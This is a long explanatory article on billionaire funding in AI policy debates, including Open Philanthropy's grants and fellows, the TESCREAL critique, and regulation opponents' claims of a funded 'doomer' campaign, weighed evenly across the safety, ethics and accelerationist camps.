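# Billionaire money in AI debates: does the criticism of AI safety's donors apply to every side?

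## Donor power and the three camps in AI debates

Nonprofits, research institutes and political committees do much of the arguing over how governments should treat artificial intelligence. Many of them depend on donations, and some of the largest come from people who made fortunes in technology. Critics of AI safety groups point to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of the money that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gives out. Defenders of those groups answer that AI ethics groups take money from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Both can point to the venture capitalists behind campaigns against AI regulation. If all these accusations are true, it is not obvious that any of them helps one side against another. This is the idea behind the symmetry objection,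 that a complaint about funding that applies to every camp cannot count against only one.

### The camps

AI safety groups worry mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or one that helps someone build a biological weapon. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the camp back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, but turned to the dangers in 2005. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, gained influence in the field during the 2010s. Open Philanthropy started a program on AI risk in 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker. The camp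 began with technical research and moved heavily into policy after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

AI ethics groups focus mainly on harm that AI does now, including discrimination, surveillance, labor abuses, and the power of the companies that own the systems. Ben Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, links the field's growth to a series of scandals. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts mislabeled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. University institutes followed, including the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, as did grants from MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network. Green is critical of much of this. He argues that companies also adopted the language of ethics, partly to hold off regulation, so a corporate ethics team and an outside group that attacks the same corporation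 may both carry the label.

Accelerationists want AI developed fast, with few legal limits. The best-known statement of this view is probably "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an October 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas to fight. Many people oppose a particular AI law without sharing any of these views. A company may dislike the compliance costs, a developer of free software may fear liability, and a conservative may think the states or Congress should stay out of it.

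Many people and groups fit none of these descriptions, or fit several. Campos and Schiff warn that their account of the safety and ethics communities will "oversimplify and mischaracterize many individuals and organizations". The two communities share worries about privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and independent auditing. The labels are also loose. Green lists OpenAI's founding in 2015 among the technology industry's ethics efforts, while Campos and Schiff treat it as a turning point for AI safety. Donors don't always stay in one camp either. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and he became the first investor in DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. DeepMind set out to build the technology the institute feared. Campos and Schiff add that people in the safety camp still disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger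 or have done more than anyone to bring it closer.

### Where "philanthrocapitalism" comes from

"Philanthrocapitalism", the word critics now use for donor power, began as praise. The journalist Matthew Bishop recalls in *Still seeking good billionaires* that he coined it in early 2006, in a special report on giving for *The Economist*, to describe an approach he thought could bring a golden era in philanthropy. Two years later, he and the economist Michael Green published a book about it, subtitled *How the rich can save the world and why we should let them*. They admired self-made people, above all Bill Gates, and expected them to apply the habits that had made them rich to problems like disease and education.

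Scholars disagree about what "philanthrocapitalism" means. *You've Been Framed* (Haydon, Jung and Russell, 2021) reviewed 186 academic articles and found that some used the word for business methods in charity, some for market methods, and others for companies doing good at a profit. The sense relevant to AI is giving by the very rich that uses business methods and aims to reshape public policy or institutions. This kind of giving may not be new. In an interview with Jonny Gordon-Farleigh (*Linsey McGoey*, 2022), the sociologist Linsey McGoey pointed out that Carnegie and Rockefeller were hands-on donors who talked constantly about efficiency.

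By 2011 the term "philanthrocapitalism" was drawing criticism. In *Point-Counterpoint*, a printed debate with Bishop and Green, Kavita Ramdas, a former head of the Global Fund for Women, wrote that critics minded the money less than the power to make policy and set agendas that came with it. Bishop and Green replied that she had been selective. They said George Soros had backed movements for social change for decades, and Omidyar was paying for technology that helps citizens hold governments to account. Defenders of philanthrocapitalism thus cited Omidyar, whose money now supports AI ethics work, as an example of it done well. *The Economist* itself gave up on the idea in 2024, according to the magazine *Alliance*, which thought it should have done so sooner.

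### The four complaints

Critics of philanthrocapitalism argue that it turns private wealth into public power without democratic accountability. People group several complaints under this critique, but each needs different evidence.

Complaint 1 is that big donors hold power over public decisions and answer to nobody for it. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, made the case in his book *Just Giving* (2018). A business has to please customers and a politician has to face voters. A foundation has neither. Nothing that the Gates Foundation does can put the Ford Foundation out of business, as Reich told Edward Carver (2020), in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*. Outsiders may not even be able to see what a foundation is up to: more than 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 private foundations in the United States had no website, Reich said in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses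 the problems with philanthropy*. Power of this kind, on his view, deserves "not gratitude but scrutiny". (His own post at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society bore the names of Marc and Laura Andreessen.)

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, author of *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, argues in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022) that philanthropy can do two kinds of harm even when donors mean well and their money helps. Citizens lose control over matters that they ought to decide together, and the people whom a gift is meant to help come under pressure to defer to the donor's idea of what is good for them. As an example of lost control, she cites the Gates Foundation's offer to help fund American states' applications for federal education money if the states could show that their plans matched its priorities for school reform. A rich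 donor's preferences shaped public policy, much as a campaign contribution might, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials presumably wanted more money for schools. Theodore Lechterman makes a more general argument in HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2022) that democracy requires people to decide public matters together on equal terms, while philanthropy lets some people decide them privately because they are rich.

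A donor's sincerity therefore does not answer complaint 1, and neither does a good result. The complaint can apply to small donors too. A single rich giver can bargain over conditions and check that the recipient keeps to them, which thousands of small givers rarely do, but Saunders-Hastings thinks a crowd of givers can also take control away from the people a decision affects. She does not want government to take over everything donors now do, since real governments often ignore people's interests too. Reich still sees a use for big foundations because they can try out ideas over longer periods than governments or companies will.

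Complaint 2 is that donors present self-interest as charity, so here their motives and money matter a great deal. The usual reference is McGoey's book *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), which is mostly about the Gates Foundation. She argues that public praise for a large gift hides what the donor gets out of it. In the interview with Gordon-Farleigh, her example was Yvon Chouinard, founder of the clothing company Patagonia, who moved most of the shares in his $3 billion company to a nonprofit that can spend on politics. The press called this selfless, but by the estimate she cites, it also saved him about £700 million in tax.

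McGoey also claims more broadly that rich donors' business practices produce the poverty that their gifts then relieve. Bishop and Green flatly deny this. In the debate with Ramdas, they wrote that Gates and Warren Buffett are not rich because the poor are poor, and that Microsoft would sell more if the poor were richer. A hostile review, Philanthropy Roundtable's *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2016), accused McGoey of "repeated insinuations that generous deeds are inevitably bound up with self-interest". That objection has some merit. If every gift is selfish by definition, the complaint does not distinguish one donor from another. It becomes testable once somebody names the asset, the policy and how the policy would raise the asset's value.

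Complaint 3, capture of the agenda, concerns what happens to the groups that take the money. Funders can use grants to pull a movement's priorities toward their own, which the political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls movement capture. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), she studied the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which in its early decades put lynching and mob violence at the top of its program. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no large donor in sight for that work. The Garland Fund, a foundation with white leadership, then offered the NAACP the biggest donation it had ever received, but tied the money to work on segregated education instead. Francis read both organizations' correspondence and coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 to track how often the board discussed violence, education, labor and voting. She concludes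 that the fund was a principal cause of the NAACP's shift toward education.

Francis's point is that black leaders had wanted to deal with violence first. The schools campaign still led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, so a captured agenda can achieve a great deal. She expects capture where an organization is young and funders are few, or where money has become dangerously short. A funder who only picks out groups that already agree with it helps them reach more people without changing anybody's mind, which may be bad for public debate but isn't capture. The wider evidence is less clear than the NAACP case. Haydon and colleagues cite an earlier review of 599 sources on nonprofits that had become more businesslike, often to please funders, which found mixed evidence on whether those groups had drifted from their missions. They also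 describe a land-rights organization in India whose local staff took a Gates Foundation project designed around economic growth and quietly turned it into one about women's rights.

When the Ford Foundation began funding civil rights work in the late 1960s, by far its largest grants went to just two organizations, and one of its program officers described a preference for "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street". The Rockefeller Archive Center presents this as a case of movement capture in Francis's sense.

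Complaint 4 is that donors do not pay the full cost of their gifts, because the state gives part of the money back through tax deductions, and gives more back to the rich. In Reich's example in Stanford News, someone taxed at 40 percent who gives $1,000 to a soup kitchen saves $400 in tax, so the gift costs $600. For someone taxed at 20 percent, the same gift costs $800. By 2020, Reich's low estimate of the revenue the Treasury lost through these deductions was $60 billion a year, not counting the further advantage that a foundation's investments grow almost untaxed. He likes a story about Soros, who supposedly banged the table at a staff meeting and said that this was his money and they would do it his way. A junior employee answered that roughly half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury and, in the version that Carver printed, did not last long in the job.

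Reich would replace the deduction with a credit of the same size for everyone, perhaps $1,000 each. Saunders-Hastings suggests allowing the deduction only for gifts without conditions, which would also weaken complaints 1 and 3 somewhat. But complaint 4 applies only to money that gets the tax break, and a lot of political money does not.

### The legal vehicles

Under American law, donors can give to several kinds of organization, which differ in what they may do with the money and in who can see where it came from. Private foundations and public charities are both charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to the IRS guidance *EO operational requirements*, a family or small group usually controls a private foundation and a few sources fund it, while a public charity gets more of its support from the general public or government. A 501(c)(4) group is a "social welfare" nonprofit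 with more political freedom. A super PAC is a political committee that exists to spend on elections.

| Vehicle | Lobbying on laws | Elections | Tax deduction for the giver | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Taxed, with an exception for nonpartisan research | Forbidden | Yes | Yes, and its grants too |
| Public charity | Limited | Forbidden | Yes | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited | Allowed, if not the main activity | Generally no | Usually no |
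| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | No | Yes, though a donor may itself be a group |

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a public charity does, which is a vague limit. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), written for Congress, describes a numerical test that a charity can choose instead. Under this test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 percent of its first $500,000 of expenditures, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million in total could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying before owing tax on any excess. Private foundations cannot use this test.

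"Lobbying" here means trying to influence legislation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Chung explains that a charity is generally not lobbying when it publishes nonpartisan research, testifies because a committee asked it to, or presses a government agency on something other than legislation. A foundation can therefore fund a great deal of work that shapes AI policy while spending nothing on lobbying in the legal sense. Complaint 1 applies to that work as much as to any other.

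A 501(c)(4) group has much more freedom to engage in politics. Under IRS guidance, lobbying may be its only activity. It may also work in elections, so long as that is not its primary activity. McGoey's claim that Chouinard's nonprofit faces no limits on political donations is therefore a little too strong. The group reports its political activity to the IRS, but the public does not normally learn who paid for it. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the report lists the group as the donor, and the person who supplied the money can remain anonymous. Some rich people also give through ordinary limited liability companies, which file no public list of grants.

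### Endowed foundations and living donors

Because a funder's legal form does not show who is in charge, it also helps to distinguish endowed foundations from living donors. An endowed foundation spends the returns on a past gift, often with no living founder in control. Boards of trustees run Ford and MacArthur, and the men whose fortunes they spend died long ago. A living donor still directs where the money goes, personally or through an organization. Moskovitz and Tuna are living donors, although professional staff at Coefficient Giving choose most of the grants. Omidyar is also a living donor, though people tend to mention him alongside Ford and MacArthur.

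The distinction matters most for complaint 2. No founder stands to get richer if a Ford grant changes a law, whereas a living donor may own shares in the companies the law would affect. The distinction matters much less for complaint 1. The public cannot remove trustees who appoint their own successors any more easily than it can remove a billionaire, and a foundation with a permanent endowment can outlast its critics.

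## The charge that billionaire money distorts AI safety

In November 2022, a few weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote in *Wired* that research priorities follow the funding. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism. Gebru argued that he and other billionaires close to the movement had put so much money into AI that the field promised a glorious future while its products hurt marginalized people in the present. She had worked on AI ethics at Google, which by her account fired her over her concerns about language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter big technology companies' influence.

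Gebru explained why these ideas appeal to the very rich in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent years in the movement before turning against it. She called the outlook "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations" and with the billionaires who fund it. In her account, nobody in the movement tells billionaires to stop being billionaires or to give their money to people who are alive now. They hear instead that they are clever and important, and that humanity needs them to prevent a catastrophe. Her example was Elon Musk, who on this view need not worry much about racial discrimination in his factory because he is saving humanity.

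This can be true even if the donors are sincere, since a person can believe in a cause that also excuses him from more awkward ones. But the description fits Moskovitz badly, because a lot of his money goes to people alive now. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it was still spending less each year on AI risk than on global health or on scientific research.

Gebru also gave a history of the AI companies in which fear of the technology repeatedly leads to more funding for it. Musk joined Thiel in funding DeepMind's attempt to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost any mental task. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became afraid and started OpenAI. Then some of OpenAI's staff decided it wasn't careful enough and left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars that came mostly from Bankman-Fried. In 2023 Musk signed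 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and soon afterwards announced his own AI company. Gebru said that ten years earlier, people in her field could laugh at this crowd or avoid it. By 2023 its members were leading the funding, and she felt that they were keeping her from doing her job.

Many people in the safety camp would accept much of that history. But Gebru does not distinguish investments from gifts. Bankman-Fried's company bought shares in Anthropic, which is different from giving a grant to a nonprofit that wants to restrict AI companies, even if the same person pays for both.

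Other critics say the influence affects what researchers can publish. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society edited a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In their introduction, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), they wrote that mainstream computer science appears "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". They argued that computer scientists cannot even name this power in their own journals. Their complaint is more about the industry as a whole than about AI safety's donors.

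### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico extended the charge from research to lawmaking. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work inside the US government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and places them. Open Philanthropy had provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

The fellows drew attention because of where they were placed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his main lieutenants were Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, that each of the three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed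 a licensing system for AI, and his fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce. All of this was legal. Lazzaro explains that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover such fellows' salaries.

Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, partly because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic (Moskovitz had invested his own money in Anthropic). Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two computer scientists who work on the present harms of AI, objected that the fellows would bring with them talk of catastrophe, which they thought was crowding out attention to harms that people were already suffering. The investigation described a network pushing Washington to focus on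 long-term risks. The network's critics feared this would come at the expense of "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

Lazzaro presented the fellows as another case of Silicon Valley buying influence, and noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than twenty times what the first Horizon group cost. But spending is a poor measure of influence here, because a fellow works in the senator's office and may help write the senator's questions, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. If the complaint is about unaccountable power, a small sum that places someone near the drafting of a law may matter more than a large sum spent on advertisements.

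Horizon replied that it does not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy replied that it funds people who do not share its concerns. Both statements may well be true, but they do little to settle whether the money favors the funder's views. A program does not need to screen for beliefs if most applicants already agree with its funder, and a funder can support some people who disagree while supporting far more who agree. Settling the question would take a count of what fellows believed before they arrived and what they worked on afterwards.

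The grants to think tanks are better documented. Politico also wrote about Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, a large research organization that advises the government, and to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET would not have started when it did without the money. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, made in January 2019 to launch it. Politico put a later grant at $42 million, as did *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self fund through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. Open Philanthropy lists that grant, made in August 2021, as $38.92 million over three years, and lists another $8 million grant from January 2021. By the funder's figures, one donor's organization committed about $102 million to a new think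 tank in under three years. The Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities also gave CSET money.

Open Philanthropy also published its reasons, which both sides of this dispute can cite. It thought that national security officials were too attached to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and it wanted people near them who took those dangers seriously. It chose CSET partly because of the center's first director, Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official whom it described as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and who broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. The center's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. So for the largest of these grants, at least, Open Philanthropy chose the recipient partly because they agreed with each other.

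This was not movement capture of the kind Francis found at the NAACP, because CSET had no earlier agenda for a donor to pull it away from. The funder created an institution whose founders already agreed with it, and gave it enough money to make itself heard. Nor did CSET turn into a campaign about human extinction. By the time of the later grant it had produced more than 120 reports, on subjects such as military AI, robotics patents and methods for working with small amounts of data. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. When he did leave, it kept paying under his successor, Dewey Murdick, who told The Hoya that the new money gave the center more freedom to look for important problems. (Matheny went on to run RAND, so the funder was soon supporting him there as well.)

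The critics could have made more of one passage in the grant record. Under "Risks and reservations", Open Philanthropy worried in 2019 that heavy government involvement in AI, "especially regulation", could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might bring it about by drawing attention to the subject. The main funder of AI safety was therefore wary of the rules that AI ethics groups wanted. By the autumn of 2023, it was harder to describe the whole network as wary of regulation, because one of its fellows was in the office of a senator who wanted to make AI companies apply for licenses.

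Politico's reporting is good evidence of access, which is enough to support the complaint about power without accountability, because voters had no say in who paid for Heinrich's or Young's AI adviser. Showing that the money changed what those senators did would require evidence like the board minutes that Francis used, perhaps drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow arrived.

### The TESCREAL paper

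Gebru and Torres set out their fullest case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which *First Monday* published in April 2024. The acronym covers seven outlooks that they regard as one family:

- transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings radically with technology
- extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, from around 1990
- singularitarianism, the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people
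- cosmism, which adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe
- rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what people do now

Much of the paper is about eugenics. On DAIR's page introducing it, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the two authors trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century and say that the old prejudices survive in the movement. A reader can reject that history and still accept their claims about money, which rest on reporting about projects and about financial links between organizations.

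Jaiswal (2025), summarizing *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists the donors as Musk, Thiel, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin (who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum), Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen. According to her summary, these current and former billionaires subscribe to the bundle's ideologies or share their vision of the future, and have together put "tens of billions of dollars" into it. Gebru and Torres argue that this money is behind much of the research aimed at AGI. They add that talk of safety benefits the companies, because a firm trying to build AGI can present itself as an AI safety organization while it releases unsafe products, gathers power and avoids answering for harm it has already done.

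Gebru and Torres's version of the charge also covers accelerationists. Critics of AI ethics are often answered with the question of why they never mention the venture capitalists on the other side, but Gebru and Torres do mention them, including Andreessen. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the movement has two schools, accelerationists and "doomers", who want much the same future and differ over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. An article by Torres that DAIR's page quotes says that the visions of effective altruists and of the most committed accelerationists are "more or less identical". Andreessen seems not to have objected to the association. For a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

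The figure of tens of billions of dollars is so broad that it is a very bad measure of what donors have spent on AI safety groups, though it may be a fair measure of what rich believers in AGI have spent on AGI. It is hundreds of times what CSET received, and CSET's first grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards, so most of the total can hardly be philanthropy. Most of it is presumably investment in companies. A reader who sees Moskovitz's name beside the figure could easily mistake it for the amount donated to AI safety groups.

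In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objects to the category itself by comparing Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that will not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen wants no delay at all. Brennan grants that they share assumptions most outsiders find strange, such as that AI is among the most important technologies for the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to other stars. A medieval peasant would likewise find Republicans and Democrats very similar, because both take liberal democracy for granted. Brennan thinks Torres goes wrong by writing as if everyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and want nothing to do with transhumanism.

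Gebru and Torres do allow for some of this. According to Jaiswal, they say the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone working toward AGI subscribes to them. Globaia's online guide to the paper sorts people by ideology and lists Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried under effective altruism, not under all seven ideologies. Brennan mainly objects to Torres's many other articles, which make such distinctions less often.

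Brennan also answers people who find the fellowships and fundraising sinister. Torres's list of alarming behavior includes taking part in government, raising money, coaching people to talk to journalists and winning over good communicators, and Brennan points out that "All social movements do these things." This is a good reply to the suggestion of a plot but a weaker one to the complaint about power, because most social movements cannot pay for four senators' advisers. Brennan argues more convincingly that the real disagreement is about facts. A donor who pays people to warn Congress is correcting a blind spot if AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years, but is wasting the time of people with real problems to solve if the danger is a fantasy. Calling this influence a distortion means assuming an answer about whether the danger is real, which a list of grants cannot settle.

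Criticism of the acronym has also come from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory in an essay that defends "left futurism". They share some of the criticism of the ideas, and certainly of the rich men who hold them, and they accept that billionaires hold too much power over AI. But they deny that the ideas belong to the billionaires. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has had a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres leave out in order to connect everyone to a reactionary elite. The two men later made their case for another kind of futurism on the political podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

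The category is not much use for following money. It explains why Moskovitz and Andreessen both care so much about AI, but it cannot predict where either man's money will go when a legislature takes up a bill. Their money has ended up on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Gebru and Torres would probably reply that they object to this very quarrel, since both sides leave out exploited workers and people misidentified by face recognition.

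### Crowding out since 2023

Researchers can test Raji and Venkatasubramanian's worry more easily than the rest of the charge, and some evidence now exists. In their response to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Gebru and her colleagues set out priorities that the critics thought would lose out. They wanted action on synthetic text that pollutes the information people rely on, the exploitation or displacement of workers by AI companies, the use of AI against refugees at borders, and false accusations caused by face recognition.

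In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found that exposure to stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the experiment, concludes that it weighs against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which talk of extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harms. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can still overlook documented social, economic and environmental harms. As of September 2026, the review treated the dispute as open, particularly on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

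*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one premise of this claim, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI and so draws attention away from the damage AI is doing. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and their investment then made people worry about where AI was going. Even if the talk did raise investment, people would not necessarily pay less attention to present harms. Companies' own statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. OpenAI also appears to have tried to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be strange if it hoped to use catastrophic harms as a distraction.

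The point about ChatGPT is fair for the investment boom after 2022, which fear of AI may not have caused. But it does less to undermine Gebru's history, because that fear helped to start OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT set off the boom. OpenAI's founders raised their first money partly by arguing that someone careful had to build AGI before someone careless did.

Neither the experiment nor the analysis of the premises offers much evidence about Congress, which is what Politico's critics had in mind. A senator's office has only a few people and a few hours for AI, so an adviser who spends the week on biological weapons can't spend it on hiring software. Crowding out is more plausible there than in public opinion, because a member of the public can easily worry about both, but it is also much harder to measure. Legislatures can act on both kinds of risk. In the autumn of 2025, California's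 governor signed a law that makes large AI developers publish how they will handle catastrophic risks, and about two weeks later signed another that requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. One kind of law therefore does not always displace the other, though nobody can say what else the state might have passed if fewer people had been working on catastrophic risks.

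The evidence is weakest for the claim that safety grants take money from AI ethics. A grant from Moskovitz to CSET does so only if he or a similar donor would otherwise have funded AI ethics. His interest in AI came from effective altruism and its worry about catastrophe, so without that worry the money might well have gone to malaria nets. If safety money crowds out work on present harms, it probably does so indirectly, because safety groups hire researchers and fill advisory posts that AI ethics groups would have wanted.

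## The same charge from opponents of AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation also criticize Moskovitz and the other donors, but they think the donors have frightened people into wanting rules that would hold back a useful technology. Gebru's objection is nearly the opposite. She thinks the donors draw attention away from the harm that AI companies already do.

Opponents of AI regulation argue roughly that, over about ten years, a handful of rich people who shared an unusual philosophy paid for research institutes, fellowships and open letters about human extinction. In their account, reporters treated the people these donors funded as independent experts, and the public became afraid. When politicians then felt they had to act, organizations with the same donors were ready with advisers and proposals. The costs of those proposals, they argue, would fall on startups and on developers who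 give their software away. Someone who thinks AI is somewhat dangerous could still find this troubling.

### Weiss-Blatt's tally

Much of the evidence comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In her Techdirt essay *2023*, which looks back on that year, she wrote that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on AI existential risk since 2014. She based this figure on the organizations' websites and public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from smaller sources such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund. She left out spending on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

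Weiss-Blatt's best examples are the two open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized the first, which called for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety organized the second, which compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By her figures, Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds and Open Philanthropy over 90 percent of the center's. Newspaper readers would have seen long lists of signatories and could not have guessed that each organization depended so heavily on one donor. Still, funding an organization that writes a letter is different from paying the people who sign it. Weiss-Blatt herself notes that many who signed the first letter did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

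She later raised the total in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. She gave two summaries of the spending, $500 million and $883 million, and said that neither included FLI's $665 million. Adding it gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million is hard to reconcile with her earlier figure of nearly 90 percent for Musk's share of FLI's money, because he would have had to give roughly $600 million. Presumably the percentage covers only part of FLI's history.

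The exact total matters less now because the largest donor's figures are bigger. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its expected total for 2026 is about twice what Weiss-Blatt first counted for the whole movement over nearly a decade.

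But these totals are for reducing risk, and they do not measure how much anyone spent on frightening people. Coefficient's figures cover technical research, security and recruiting people into the field. To show that donors manufactured public fear, Weiss-Blatt would need to separate the money for persuasion from the rest.

Her points about lobbying are more substantial. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she writes that safety groups want strict licensing, limits on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. She also says they test messages about extinction on people of different parties, ages and education levels. Campaigns of every kind test messages, but doing so makes these groups look less like scientists simply reporting their findings.

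In the same essay, Weiss-Blatt accuses effective altruism of using global poverty as bait. She quotes forum posts in which prominent members, including Yudkowsky, say that AI risk should not be the movement's public face. These posts are embarrassing, and they show that some people were thinking about recruitment when they talked about malaria, but they don't support her conclusion that the founders planned a deception "from day one". A 2019 guide she also quotes told members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.

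### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up her research in a post on X in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said effective altruist billionaires fund (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money."

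The poll is very weak evidence for this. China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each, including what newspapers may print. Other rich countries where the safety donors spent little would make a better comparison.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a more useful answer, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, cites a study that found American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. If donors spent a billion dollars trying to make the public afraid of extinction, they had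 little success. Talk of extinction may have made people uneasy about AI in general, but Sacks would need to show that.

The timing does not fit well either, because safety donors seem to have started buying large audiences too recently to explain much of the distrust Sacks was complaining about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade in which they spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, and treats paid social media videos as a change of strategy. Donors can evidently buy a large audience, as Sacks says. ControlAI, a group that pays for social media videos, drew only about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science program *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

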